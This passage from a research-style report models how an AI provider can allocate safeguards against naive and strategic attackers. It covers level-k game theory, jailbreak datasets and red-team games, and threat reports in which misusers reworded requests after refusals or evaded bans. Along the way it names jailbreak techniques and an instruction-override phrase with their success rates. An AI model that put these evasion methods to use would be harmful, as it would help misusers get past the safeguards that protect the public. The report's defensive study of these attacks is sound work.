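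Level-0 attackers don't respond to the policy, but the provider can still include them in such a game by treating nine tenths of them as a type that gains only from route A and the other tenth as a type that gains only from route B. Each type's best response then stays the same whatever the policy is.

The provider can solve the game case by case. It first assumes that strategic attackers take A, which they do only if c is at most 0.625, and finds the best policy in that range. It then assumes that they take B, finds the best policy in the remaining range, and keeps the policy with the smaller loss. This example has only two cases, but five strategic types with ten routes each would produce 100,000 combinations of responses.

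The provider uses a single policy because it can't tell the types apart. If it could, and the 100 per cent limit applied to each group separately, it would cover A fully against level-0 attackers and use the balanced split against strategic ones. With q at 50 per cent, the loss would fall from 3.3 to about 2.2 per attacker. That reduction is the most the provider could gain from identifying attackers' types in this example, assuming no attackers pretend to be naive.

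### Taking the provider's side

Bayesian games usually assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the probabilities of the types, know that the other side knows them, and so on. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this assumption strict and unrealistic. Banks and colleagues add that in security the two sides have strong reasons to conceal what they know.

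*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a framework that combines game theory with statistical risk analysis. It helps only one side, here the provider, and relies on that side's beliefs alone. The provider assigns a probability to each thing an attacker might do, then chooses the policy with the best expected result. The attacker doesn't need to agree with these probabilities or even know them.

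Banks and colleagues divide the provider's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have acted, such as whether a particular attempt gets through. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's payoffs, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker makes decisions. In the two-route example, q is the probability that an attacker responds to the policy, so it expresses concept uncertainty.

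The attacker's choice is the hardest thing to assign a probability to. Banks and colleagues recommend solving the attacker's problem many times with different plausible payoffs and counting how often each choice comes out best.

Suppose the provider thinks success on route B is equally likely to be worth anything from 4 to 8 to a strategic attacker, instead of exactly 6, while the harm to the provider remains 6. If the provider covers A at 65 per cent, the attacker prefers B whenever success there is worth more than about 5.4, which has a probability of about 0.65. The provider can repeat this calculation for other levels of coverage and compare the losses. Its best policy still jumps, but now from full coverage of A to about 67 per cent, and at a strategic share of about 56 per cent instead of 58.

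If an attacker can't see the policy, the provider must also estimate what the attacker expects. If the attacker reasons one step, the provider needs the attacker's payoffs, their view of the chances of success, and the coverage they expect. If the attacker reasons two steps, the provider must work out that expected coverage from three more estimates of what the attacker believes about the provider: what it values, what chances of success it assumes, and how it expects attackers to behave. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the provider has no information to base an estimate on, and treating the possibilities there as roughly equally likely.

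### The level-k version, step by step

Level-k reasoning can limit this regress. Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, combine it with adversarial risk analysis. They say the method needs only modest computation and few expert judgements, and they apply it to a defender whose countermeasures the attacker may or may not learn of before deciding whether and how to attack.

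The method builds up each side's expected behaviour one level at a time. Applied to the two-route example, it goes as follows.

1. The provider works out what attackers at each level would do, starting from its assumptions about level 0. In the earlier calculation, a level-1 attacker takes A and a level-2 attacker takes B.
2. It adds the probability, r, that an attacker learns the real policy before acting. Attackers who learn it take the better route, and the others do what their level predicts.
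3. It chooses the coverage that minimises its expected loss against the resulting behaviour.

If the provider is uncertain about payoffs, the first step produces a probability for each route instead of a single choice.

The provider should cover A fully against level-1 attackers if r is below 62.5 per cent, and cover B fully against level-2 attackers if r is below 37.5 per cent. Above each threshold, the balanced split is best. If r is 20 per cent, the provider loses 2 per level-2 attacker by covering B fully, compared with 3.75 under the balanced split.

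So guessing an attacker's level correctly is most valuable when the policy is hard to discover. A provider has some influence over r because it decides how much to publish about its safeguards and how much its refusals reveal. It can't rely on secrecy for long if attackers share what they find. The related *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* combines level-k reasoning with worst-case planning, for players who can set bounds on unknown quantities but can't assign probabilities to them.

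### When one safeguard covers several routes

In the example, the provider can strengthen one route only by taking coverage from another. DuBois, Peper and Albert (2023), in *Interdicting attack plans with boundedly-rational players and multiple attackers*, study defences that can overlap. They represent an attack as a path through a network of steps, each with a probability of success. The attacker chooses the path with the highest overall probability of success, and the defender buys security controls that make particular steps harder.

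In their introductory example, thieves can steal a computer server by two paths, with success probabilities of 9 and 10.2 per cent, and the defender can afford one of three controls. Opportunistic thieves take the easier path, so a defender who expects only them buys the control that most reduces its chance of success. Slightly more strategic thieves foresee this and take the other path, so a defender who expects only them buys a control that protects that path. But a defender who expects 75 per cent opportunists and 25 per cent strategic thieves should buy the third control, which isn't the best choice against either group alone.

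Account bans and identity checks might fill this role for an AI provider, since they apply however an attacker words a request. Suppose that spending the whole budget on identity checks would stop 70 per cent of attempts on both routes. The provider would then lose 2.88 per level-0 attacker and 3 per strategic attacker. That is better than the balanced split for any q, and better than guarding only A once q exceeds about 43 per cent. The calculation omits honest users put off by identity checks, and counting them could easily reverse the result.

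DuBois and colleagues model attackers with level-k reasoning. Their defender uses something closer to a cognitive hierarchy and plans for attackers at every lower level. They prove that the defender's problem is submodular, meaning that a control adds less protection when more controls are already in place. Fast approximate methods can therefore handle large problems and find a set of controls that achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

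In their model, attackers don't know which controls the defender has chosen. If attackers do know, the returns from adding controls can increase instead. Suppose the provider in the two-route example could guard each route either completely or not at all. Guarding only B doesn't reduce strategic attackers' gain, because they take A and still gain 10. But if A is already guarded, guarding B too reduces their gain from 6 to 0. A provider that adds safeguards one at a time, choosing whichever helps most at each step, could wrongly conclude that B isn't worth guarding.

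DuBois and colleagues also assume that the defender knows every path the attackers might consider. Their method can include a new vulnerability once someone has discovered it. That is suitable for the annual security planning they have in mind, but less so for jailbreaks, where a new route may matter within days.

### Proposals for AI systems

Kim and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply these methods to AI, proposing security games for three stages in the life of an AI system. During training, an auditor would choose which human ratings of the model's answers to recheck, in case some raters are trying to corrupt the model. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such ratings can noticeably change a model's answers. Before release, an organisation would divide its reviewers among subjects. After release, a provider with several models would decide which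 model should handle which tasks, knowing that attackers will look for tasks given to the weaker ones.

The plan for use after release is the closest to the provider's problem, but it allocates capable models instead of safeguards. In all three cases, the defender commits to a policy and the attacker observes it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will see the whole policy, but they defend the assumption as cautious because a policy that withstands partial leaks should also work in easier conditions.

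Caution makes safeguards less effective when most attackers are naive, as the balanced split showed. The same problem arises when Kim and colleagues use the attacker to represent accidents, such as a model giving bad medical advice. Adding reviewers to one subject doesn't cause more accidents in another, so an organisation that plans as if it did will send reviewers to subjects where little goes wrong.

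The paper contains no experiments. Its evidence comes from patrols, where it credits security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. It lists several obstacles to using the games for AI, including how hard it is to estimate the harm from each kind of failure and to learn how attackers behave from limited jailbreak records.

Han and Zhu (2025) ran experiments in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. They treat a conversation as a game with several turns, in which the system can answer a request, refuse it or steer the user elsewhere. Steering may look safe but give the attacker material for the next attempt, so their defence simulates how an attacker might continue. It stores requests that produced harmful answers, in simulation or in reality, and blocks new requests with similar meanings.

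They tested it against an automated attacker they designed. In 200 attempts on the DeepSeek-V3 model, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. Against a less directed version of the attacker, the number fell from 54.4 to 13.3. The defence helped less on another model, Llama-3.1-70B, where successes in 100 attempts by the stronger attacker fell from 33.8 to 27.2. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the results varied a good deal between runs.

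These experiments show that looking ahead can stop some attacks that a model would otherwise let through. They don't show how to divide defences across a population, because each test involved one kind of attacker. The payoffs also leave out honest users. The defender loses 1 if a jailbreak succeeds and nothing otherwise, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score. Because only a small number of simulated threats led to the blocks, Han and Zhu infer that their defence leaves ordinary use largely intact, but they report no test on ordinary requests.

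### Does modelling levels improve defence?

In the two-route example, consider the cognitive hierarchy population with an average level of 1.5. About 54 per cent of these attackers choose A if none of them can see the policy. A provider that trusts this forecast covers A fully and, if the forecast is right, loses about 2.8 per attacker, compared with 3.75 for the balanced split. But if everyone above level 0 can see the policy, the provider loses about 4.8. Compared with the balanced split, covering A fully could therefore reduce or increase the loss by about 1 per attacker.

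Evidence on whether level-based models help actual defenders comes mainly from one research group. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security*, simulated attacks on cloud computing networks with two to ten weak points. In each round, the attacker chose one point to attack and the defender chose one to protect. Both were programs that learned from experience, although in some tests the attacker chose at random. One version of the defender also forecast the attacker's next move by treating itself as level 1 and the attacker as level 0.

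The defender with the forecast protected a larger share of the data on average over ten runs. Aref and colleagues (2026) describe this advantage as small and report it in networks with at least four points. Whether the attacker learned or chose at random made more difference than whether the defender had the forecast. The forecast was also based on the correct assumption that the attacker had no model of the defender. The simulations therefore suggest that a correct model of the attacker's level helps a little, but they did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

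The 2025 paper also included the experiment with 80 software and IT workers, and reported that those who saw the forecasts protected more data. The 2026 paper gives the same participant numbers, session times and average completion times, so it evidently reanalyses the same sessions, this time with statistical tests. Over all 40 rounds, people who saw the forecasts protected 85.9 per cent of the data by value and the others 85.3 per cent. If the forecasts had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33).

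A late benefit might not show in the average, because the attacking program chose mostly at random at first, and forecasts of its preferences were of little use until it had formed some. In the last ten rounds, when it chose at random only about 8 per cent of the time, the gap between the groups was larger, at 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, but still compatible with chance (p = 0.29). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.014 to 0.044, so the forecasts might have done slight harm or a modest amount of good.

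The experiment's design would have made a benefit hard to detect. An attacker could compromise at most one of the six points in a round, so even poor defenders kept most of the data and scores were close together. With 40 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, at about 0.63 standard deviations. Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect half that size would take about 175 people per group.

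The researchers also didn't assign workers to the groups at random. They posted the two versions as separate tasks on the same morning, and workers chose which to accept. Those who chose one task may have differed from those who chose the other, so even a clear gap between the groups wouldn't have shown that the forecasts caused it.

People who saw the forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for those who didn't. They may have used the forecasts to narrow down their options, or they may have followed them without much thought. Aref and colleagues suggest testing this in a future study by including some wrong forecasts, because people who just follow them would then protect less. A provider that gives its reviewers forecasts of attackers' behaviour would want to know the answer before relying on them.

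The clearest result, which was unrelated to levels, was that people in both groups were about 21 percentage points more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. A strategic attacker who noticed that a provider's reviewers tend to stay where they last caught someone could try another route.

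## What jailbreak records show about attackers

The calculations so far have used invented figures for how many attackers respond to the safeguards. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from jailbreak records, which are stored attempts to get past a model's safeguards. These records contain what people typed and often what the system answered, but seldom what the attacker expected the provider to do.

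When a request hides a harmful aim inside a story, the message alone doesn't show whether the sender guessed that plain requests get the most scrutiny, had just been refused, or copied the story from a website.

### Who ends up in each record

Only ordinary chat logs include naive misusers at anything near their real frequency, alongside many more honest users. Researchers outside AI companies have to rely on published logs, which careful criminals have good reason to avoid appearing in.

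In a red-team exercise, an organisation asks people to attack a model. The participants may be students, security enthusiasts or paid experts, as in Anthropic's bounty programmes. Public games attract volunteers who attack a model for fun. Neither group shows how many people would attack a system uninvited, and neither has much to lose by getting caught.

Threat reports describe people who misused a system for their own purposes, but only those whom a provider caught, investigated and decided to write about.

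### Two million conversations

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) asked whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than normal conversations. They combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations. About 90 per cent came from two collections of ordinary chatbot use. The rest included red-teaming at two meetings of DEF CON, a hacking conference, and conversations from ShareGPT, a website that encouraged people to post their wildest exchanges with ChatGPT.

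The researchers sorted the conversations by automatic toxicity scores. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the system scored above a threshold, as an unsuccessful one if only the user did, and as normal otherwise. By this rule, about 5 per cent of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

Creo and colleagues then analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations using a dozen measures of complexity, including message length, variety of vocabulary, how far the text could be compressed and how predictable it was to a language model. They compared groups using Cliff's delta, the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher.

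Across 36 comparisons, the average difference was 0.016. The researchers called differences below 0.15 negligible, and only three exceeded that in either direction. The largest, 0.20, was for length. It means that a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation in about 60 per cent of random pairs, ignoring ties.

In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages did not become more complex over time. The system's answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to updates to the models behind ChatGPT. They conclude that jailbreaks in ordinary use can only become so complex in practice, perhaps because of limits on human language or thought. They think this challenges the common idea that attackers and defenders are in an endless arms race.

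### Does plain wording mean shallow reasoning?

That conclusion is hard to apply to strategic attackers because the sorting rule ignores what the user intended. Someone who swears at a chatbot until it swears back counts as a successful jailbreaker. Someone who politely disguises a dangerous request may count as normal, even if the answer is toxic, because the user's words were not toxic. In the two-route example, many attackers on the indirect route would end up in the normal group, so comparing the groups would reveal little about them.

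Creo and colleagues also read a sample of conversations from the DEF CON and ShareGPT datasets. Most were general questions or tests of what the system could do, which the researchers thought were likely preparation for a later jailbreak. A strategic attacker might test a system in this way before attacking it, yet the rule would usually class these conversations as normal too.

Even with perfect sorting, the complexity of a message is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. In the level-k model, a level-4 attacker asks outright but has reasoned further than a level-2 attacker, who disguises the request. Someone might also spend a week working out which questions a provider is unlikely to check, then ask them in simple sentences.

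Creo and colleagues also offer a statistical argument for the ceiling. They found that none of their measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. But the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either, so the absence of a power law doesn't establish a ceiling.

The largest datasets also consist mostly of conversations with earlier models, which lacked the layered classifiers that some providers now use. If crude requests often worked on those models, attackers had little reason to try anything harder. The complexity that researchers measured may therefore reflect the effort needed to get past those models' safeguards rather than the most the attackers could have managed.

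Some of the study's largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, where people from the same community wrote messages of noticeably different lengths (a delta of −0.45). The task or the model they faced presumably mattered more than what kind of people they were.

The researchers caution that their logs contain only what people tried during the study period, and that experts might develop more advanced jailbreaks for others to copy. Their results do suggest that a provider can't pick out attackers by looking for unusually complex messages, but they don't provide an estimate of the strategic share, q.

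### A game that announces its defences

Gandalf, an online game made by the security company Lakera, comes closer to a test of strategic behaviour because it gives players a hint about each defence. Players have to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report in *Gandalf the Red* that more than a million players have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023.

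A randomised trial in late 2024 collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players who tried to make a chatbot reveal a password. The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to keep the password secret. Players then faced three levels in random order. One filtered for certain words, another used a second model to check the conversation, and the third gave the chatbot a long instruction describing tricks it should resist. The last level combined these defences.

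In the version with a general-purpose chatbot, 89 per cent of players passed the undefended level and 62 per cent passed the next one. About 24 per cent passed all three middle levels, and 0.7 per cent passed the last. Successful players averaged fewer than two attempts when there was no defence, but between 28 and 35 against the long instruction, depending on the model.

Those numbers show persistence but not necessarily adaptation. Someone who sent random variations, each with a one in 30 chance of working, would also need about 30 attempts on average. To tell adaptation from luck, researchers have to look at what changed from one prompt to the next.

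Pfister and colleagues selected successful sessions whose final prompt would have got past all three middle defences, and reran every prompt from those sessions against all three. A rule that ended a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped about 75 per cent of these successes. Most of the winners had therefore made several cruder attempts before finding one that worked. They resemble the learners in Nagel's guessing games more than people who foresaw the defence from the start. The replay probably overstates how many refusals they saw, though, because a player on a middle level faced only one of the three defences.

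The 75 per cent figure would also be a poor forecast for a provider that started banning accounts after three blocked prompts. Gandalf players lost only time when a prompt was blocked, but an attacker who expected a ban might practise on an open model first.

The game does show that attackers benefit from knowing the defence. When the researchers replayed final prompts from the middle levels, only 14.5 per cent failed against all three defences, so an attempt that one defence blocked could often get past another. The best approach also depended on what the chatbot was for. Telling it to disregard its earlier instructions worked about half the time when it was a text summariser, but only about a fifth of the time when it was a general assistant.

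The trial randomized the order of the middle levels, so its data could also help separate planning from learning. Researchers could compare the first prompts players sent at each level, before they had any feedback from it. If players who read a hint about a word filter sent different first prompts from those who read about a second model, the hint alone must have influenced them.

Still, Gandalf has no naive misusers and no harmful requests. A password is also equally useful however the player gets it, whereas an attacker who takes the indirect route in the example gets a less useful answer. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one narrow task and may not apply to other uses of AI.

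### Students with two hours to attack

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., October 2025) describes a smaller but more closely labelled record. The researchers gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting it to produce biased statements, harmful information or a hidden word. The researchers collected 1,364 dialogues, of which 185 were successful, and labelled them by hand according to the techniques they contained.

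The table gives results for some of the techniques. Most dialogues combined several techniques, so the same dialogue can appear in more than one row.

| Technique | Dialogues | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Gradual steering, false premises or bad examples | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
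| Ready-made triggers found by automated methods | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51 per cent of the dialogues, but this does not show that half of the attackers were strategic. The students knew that their task was to get past safeguards, and a well-known trick may have been the first thing that came to mind. Players in the hide-and-seek experiments were similarly drawn to a prominent place.

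The success rates also don't show that students moved towards whatever worked best. Gradual steering did slightly better than impersonation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Students averaged only about three prompts per dialogue, so they had little opportunity to learn which approach worked better.

Ready-made triggers, which other researchers had already discovered and the students only reused, had the highest success rate. Only 51 dialogues used them, so the true rate is uncertain. But success is not a reliable sign of deep reasoning, since a student could paste in a trigger without knowing why it worked.

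About 8 per cent of the dialogues used no technique. Giarrusso and colleagues describe this category in their text as successful direct requests, but their table lists only seven successes among its 110 dialogues. The 8 per cent doesn't estimate the share of attackers who are naive, because a student might ask plainly to see how the model responds and then choose a technique. Labels on separate dialogues can't distinguish that student from someone who never considers the safeguards, but following each student through the two hours might.

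### Misusers whom a provider caught

Threat reports contain the clearest signs of attackers planning around a provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report was released on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

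Some of the attackers had prepared for safeguards. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so three groups linked to Iranian state bodies hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers. A person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist switched between stolen access keys so that the activity blended in with that of the keys' owners. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, including through other companies that work with AI models, but every attempt failed.

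Other attackers changed their requests after a refusal. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also objected to political criteria in a scheme for scoring radio staff. The operator learned from the objection what to disguise, gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scheme. An operator building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia also negotiated milder wording after refusals. These people learned from answers they had already received, which requires less foresight than preparing for a ban.

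The Iranian groups also show that an attacker's planning can be uneven. They concealed their location when they registered, but then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation, which helped Anthropic identify them. They had evidently thought about the location check, but not about investigators reading what they wrote. This fits the laboratory finding that a person's level of reasoning varies from one situation to another.

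A provider may never see much of an attacker's planning. In the Central African case, Anthropic inferred from reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning happened before anyone sent Claude a prompt. Someone who read only the conversations would see the results of that planning but not the options the group had considered and rejected.

### Evading whom?

Strategic behaviour described in a threat report may also be aimed at a defender other than the AI developer. One Russian espionage group built AI agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. This was strategic behaviour towards the victims' defences, and it isn't evidence of what the group expected Anthropic to do.

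The same problem affects the largest set of cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and found some form of "defense evasion" in 84 per cent of accounts. The catalogue uses that term for techniques such as disguising malicious code or disabling a victim's security software, so it would be a serious mistake to read the figure as the share of attackers who plan around an AI provider's safeguards.

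Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the attacker posed, how much the model could help and how much harm might follow. Technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of its variation. This supports treating skill as a separate trait, although Claude itself graded the attackers' sophistication and the score doesn't measure how deeply they reasoned about the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI, an example of the gap between skill and potential harm.

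The highest-scoring attacker was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques from the catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers did and fewer than some low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's maximum score to how it connected Claude to hacking tools and let Claude carry out long stretches of an attack by itself. The human operators set the direction and controlled the final theft of data.

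The planning was impressive, but Guru and colleagues concentrate on how the group organised its attack rather than how it dealt with Claude's refusals. The group would rank high on skill and resources, but we can't judge its strategic sophistication towards Anthropic from a list of attack techniques. The same is true of the suspected Chinese group that used Google's Gemini.

### How a case gets into a threat report

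A misuser appears in a threat report only after passing through several filters, the first of which is that the provider must notice them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. An earlier Anthropic account describes using classifiers, as well as programs that summarise large numbers of conversations. The Central African case began with a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

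Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail about what the attackers did. Someone who asked one harmful question, met a refusal and left would probably not qualify.

Finally, the provider chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic (2025) says its team looks for sophisticated real-world cases, and in its 2026 report the company says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Published cases therefore can't show what share of misusers plan ahead. They probably overrepresent elaborate operations and omit any attackers who planned well enough to escape notice.

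The same filters make trends hard to interpret. In Guru and colleagues' data, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Both explanations are possible even if attackers reason no more deeply about safeguards than before.

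One provider's records may also contain only part of an attacker's behaviour. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat misuse on its own platform. If the same people were using both companies' systems, what looked like their first attempt on one might have followed several refusals on the other.

### What each record can say about depth of reasoning

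The four kinds of record help with different parts of the problem. The table lists what a provider could learn from each about how far ahead attackers think.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat logs | How often people ask outright, and whether an account changes its approach after a refusal | Whether a disguised first request came from foresight or copying; attempts that pass as normal |
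| Red-team exercises | Which approaches people choose when told to attack, and in what order | How many misusers would make the same effort uninvited |
| Public games | How people respond to a known defence, especially if the game assigns defences at random | How people behave when a blocked attempt could cost them an account |
| Threat reports | How particular attackers prepared for bans, location checks and refusals | How common such preparation is, or what undetected attackers do |

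A provider has better chat logs than outside researchers, because it can link attempts from the same account and knows when its safeguards changed. But it still has to infer an attacker's beliefs from their choices. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could check which figures their subjects had looked up, but providers have no such record of what attackers read or considered before typing.

Red-team organisers can learn more about attackers' reasoning by asking participants to explain it. Giarrusso and colleagues mention an earlier collection, *Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks*, in which red-teamers described their rationale and strategy. Organisers could also ask, before each attempt, which kinds of request the participant expects the provider to guard most heavily. The answers would distinguish a disguise the participant planned from one they copied. But the question might change how participants attack,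 as similar questions sometimes changed behaviour in the laboratory. Organisers could test for this by asking only a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' attacks.

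## Estimating the mix of attackers from the records

A single message doesn't show how far its sender reasoned, but a provider can estimate the mix of attackers by finding the one that best fits its records as a whole. The arithmetic is fairly simple. The main difficulties are that the records miss many successful attempts and that quite different mixes can produce the same records.

### Fitting a mixture

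The provider starts with how each type of attacker would behave. In the two-route example, this means the probability that each type takes the indirect route, B, for a given coverage of the direct route, A.

| Type | Takes B when A has 90% coverage | Takes B when A has 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Level 1, can't see the policy | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2, can't see the policy | 100% | 100% |
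| Strategic, sees the policy | 100% | 0% |

Let pₜ be the share of attackers who belong to type t, and Pₜ(x) the probability that this type makes choice x. If the provider can link several attempts to one user, the probability of that user's record is

Σₜ pₜ × [Pₜ(x₁) × Pₜ(x₂) × …]

The multiplication comes inside the sum because the model assumes that each user stays the same type throughout. Multiplying the results for all users gives the likelihood of the mix, and maximum likelihood estimation chooses the shares that maximize it.

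Suppose that all attackers are either level-0 or strategic, that A has 90 per cent coverage, and that 19 of 100 attempts, each by a different user, are on B. The probability of an attempt on B is 0.1 × (1 − q) + q, or 0.1 + 0.9q, so the likelihood is

(0.1 + 0.9q)¹⁹ × (0.9 − 0.9q)⁸¹

This is largest when 0.1 + 0.9q equals 0.19, which makes the strategic share, q, 10 per cent.

Bayesian updating gives a probability for each possible value of q rather than a single estimate. If the provider initially thinks q is equally likely to be 0, 10 or 20 per cent, the same 100 attempts change the probabilities of those values from a third each to about 2, 88 and 10 per cent respectively.

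### One user over several attempts

The provider can also update its view of a single user. Suppose it believes 10 per cent of attackers are strategic and that these attackers take the better route 90 per cent of the time. (Quantal response with λ = 0.5 predicts this 90 per cent rate when A has 90 per cent coverage.) A user then takes routes B, B, A and B, in that order.

| Attempt | Route | Probability if level-0 | Probability if strategic | Chance that the user is strategic |
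|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| 1 | B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | B | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | B | 10% | 90% | 90% |

After the first attempt, for example, the provider compares 0.1 × 0.9 for a strategic user with 0.9 × 0.1 for a level-0 user. The two products are equal, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the user is strategic.

These figures assume that a level-0 user chooses independently on each attempt. But the 10 per cent of level-0 attempts on B might all come from people who use one disguise for everything. A level-0 user who had tried B once would then always try it again, so a second attempt on B would slightly lower the chance that the user is strategic, from 50 to 47 per cent, instead of raising it to 90.

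Attackers' attempts may also depend on how their earlier ones turned out. In *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) model attackers whose next choice depends on whether their past attacks succeeded. The provider could treat attackers who learn this way as a separate type, or estimate foresight from first attempts only.

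Attackers may vary along a continuum rather than fall into a few types. Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, reanalysed the choices of about 760 people who had each played 25 to 30 security games, and estimated each player's weights on coverage, reward and penalty. When tested on choices left out of the fitting, these individual weights made the players' actual choices about 1.7 times as likely, on average, as a single set of weights for everyone did. They therefore replaced the single set with a bell-shaped distribution of weights across the population. To fit weights this way, a provider would need many attempts linked to each user, and most misusers probably don't make that many.

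### When the provider sees only what it stops

A provider's logs may contain every conversation, but the provider often recognises an attempt at misuse only when a safeguard stops it. Suppose that 10 per cent of attackers are strategic and make no errors, the rest are level-0, and A has 90 per cent coverage and B has 10 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts.

| | Route A | Route B | Share on B |
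|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 810 | 190 | 19% |
| Stopped attempts | 729 | 19 | 2.5% |
| Stopped attempts ÷ coverage | 810 | 190 | 19% |

Level-0 attackers alone would make 10 per cent of their attempts on B. A provider that fitted the mixture to the stopped attempts would find only 2.5 per cent of them on B and would conclude that it faced no strategic attackers. Even if half of all attackers were strategic, B would receive 55 per cent of attempts but only 12 per cent of the stopped ones, and the provider would estimate q at about 2 per cent.

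Dividing each count by the coverage of its route removes the bias, as the last row shows, but can't recover the lost information. The estimate for B is based on only 19 stopped attempts, so with chance variation q could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 per cent.

If B has no coverage, the correction is impossible, because the provider stops nothing there and would have to divide zero by zero. But in the example, whenever q is below about 58 per cent, the provider's best policy is to cover A fully and leave B open. A provider that did this would get no records from B, and so no warning if q later rose above the threshold.

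The correction is also unreliable if the provider is unsure of its coverage. If it stopped 10 per cent of attempts on B but thought it was stopping 20 per cent, it would estimate q at less than 1 per cent. If it thought it was stopping 5 per cent, it would estimate q at 24 per cent. Providers can measure coverage by hiring testers, but the testers' disguises may be easier or harder to catch than those of real attackers. If strategic attackers also write better disguises than level-0 attackers on the same route, the stopped attempts will underrepresent strategic attackers even after the correction.

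### Random audits

In a random audit, the provider has reviewers closely read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no safeguard flagged. Every attempt has the same chance of selection regardless of the route it took, so the provider doesn't need to correct for coverage. The provider can also use the audit to estimate coverage. If the reviewers find 50 attempts on B and the safeguards had stopped five of them, coverage of B is about 10 per cent.

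Such audits take a lot of work because most traffic is honest. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, reviewers would have to read a million requests to find about 100 malicious ones, 19 of them on B. They would also read many private conversations that had given no cause for suspicion.

The provider can reduce this burden by sampling suspicious-looking conversations more heavily, as long as every conversation has some known chance of selection. It then weights each attempt it finds by one divided by that chance. An attempt from a group that the provider samples at one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 attempts, while one from a group it samples at one in ten counts as ten.

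Audits still miss misuse disguised well enough to fool both the classifier and the reviewers. The comparison leaves out these cases, so the provider would overestimate its coverage.

### Finding snares in a Ugandan park

Wildlife rangers have a similar problem, and researchers have tried to correct for it using records of real attacks. According to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018), rangers' records cover only a small portion of poaching, because patrols miss places and poachers hide their snares well. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) calls this one-sided noise, because a snare proves that someone has been poaching, but finding nothing is weak evidence that there was no poaching if the rangers hardly searched.

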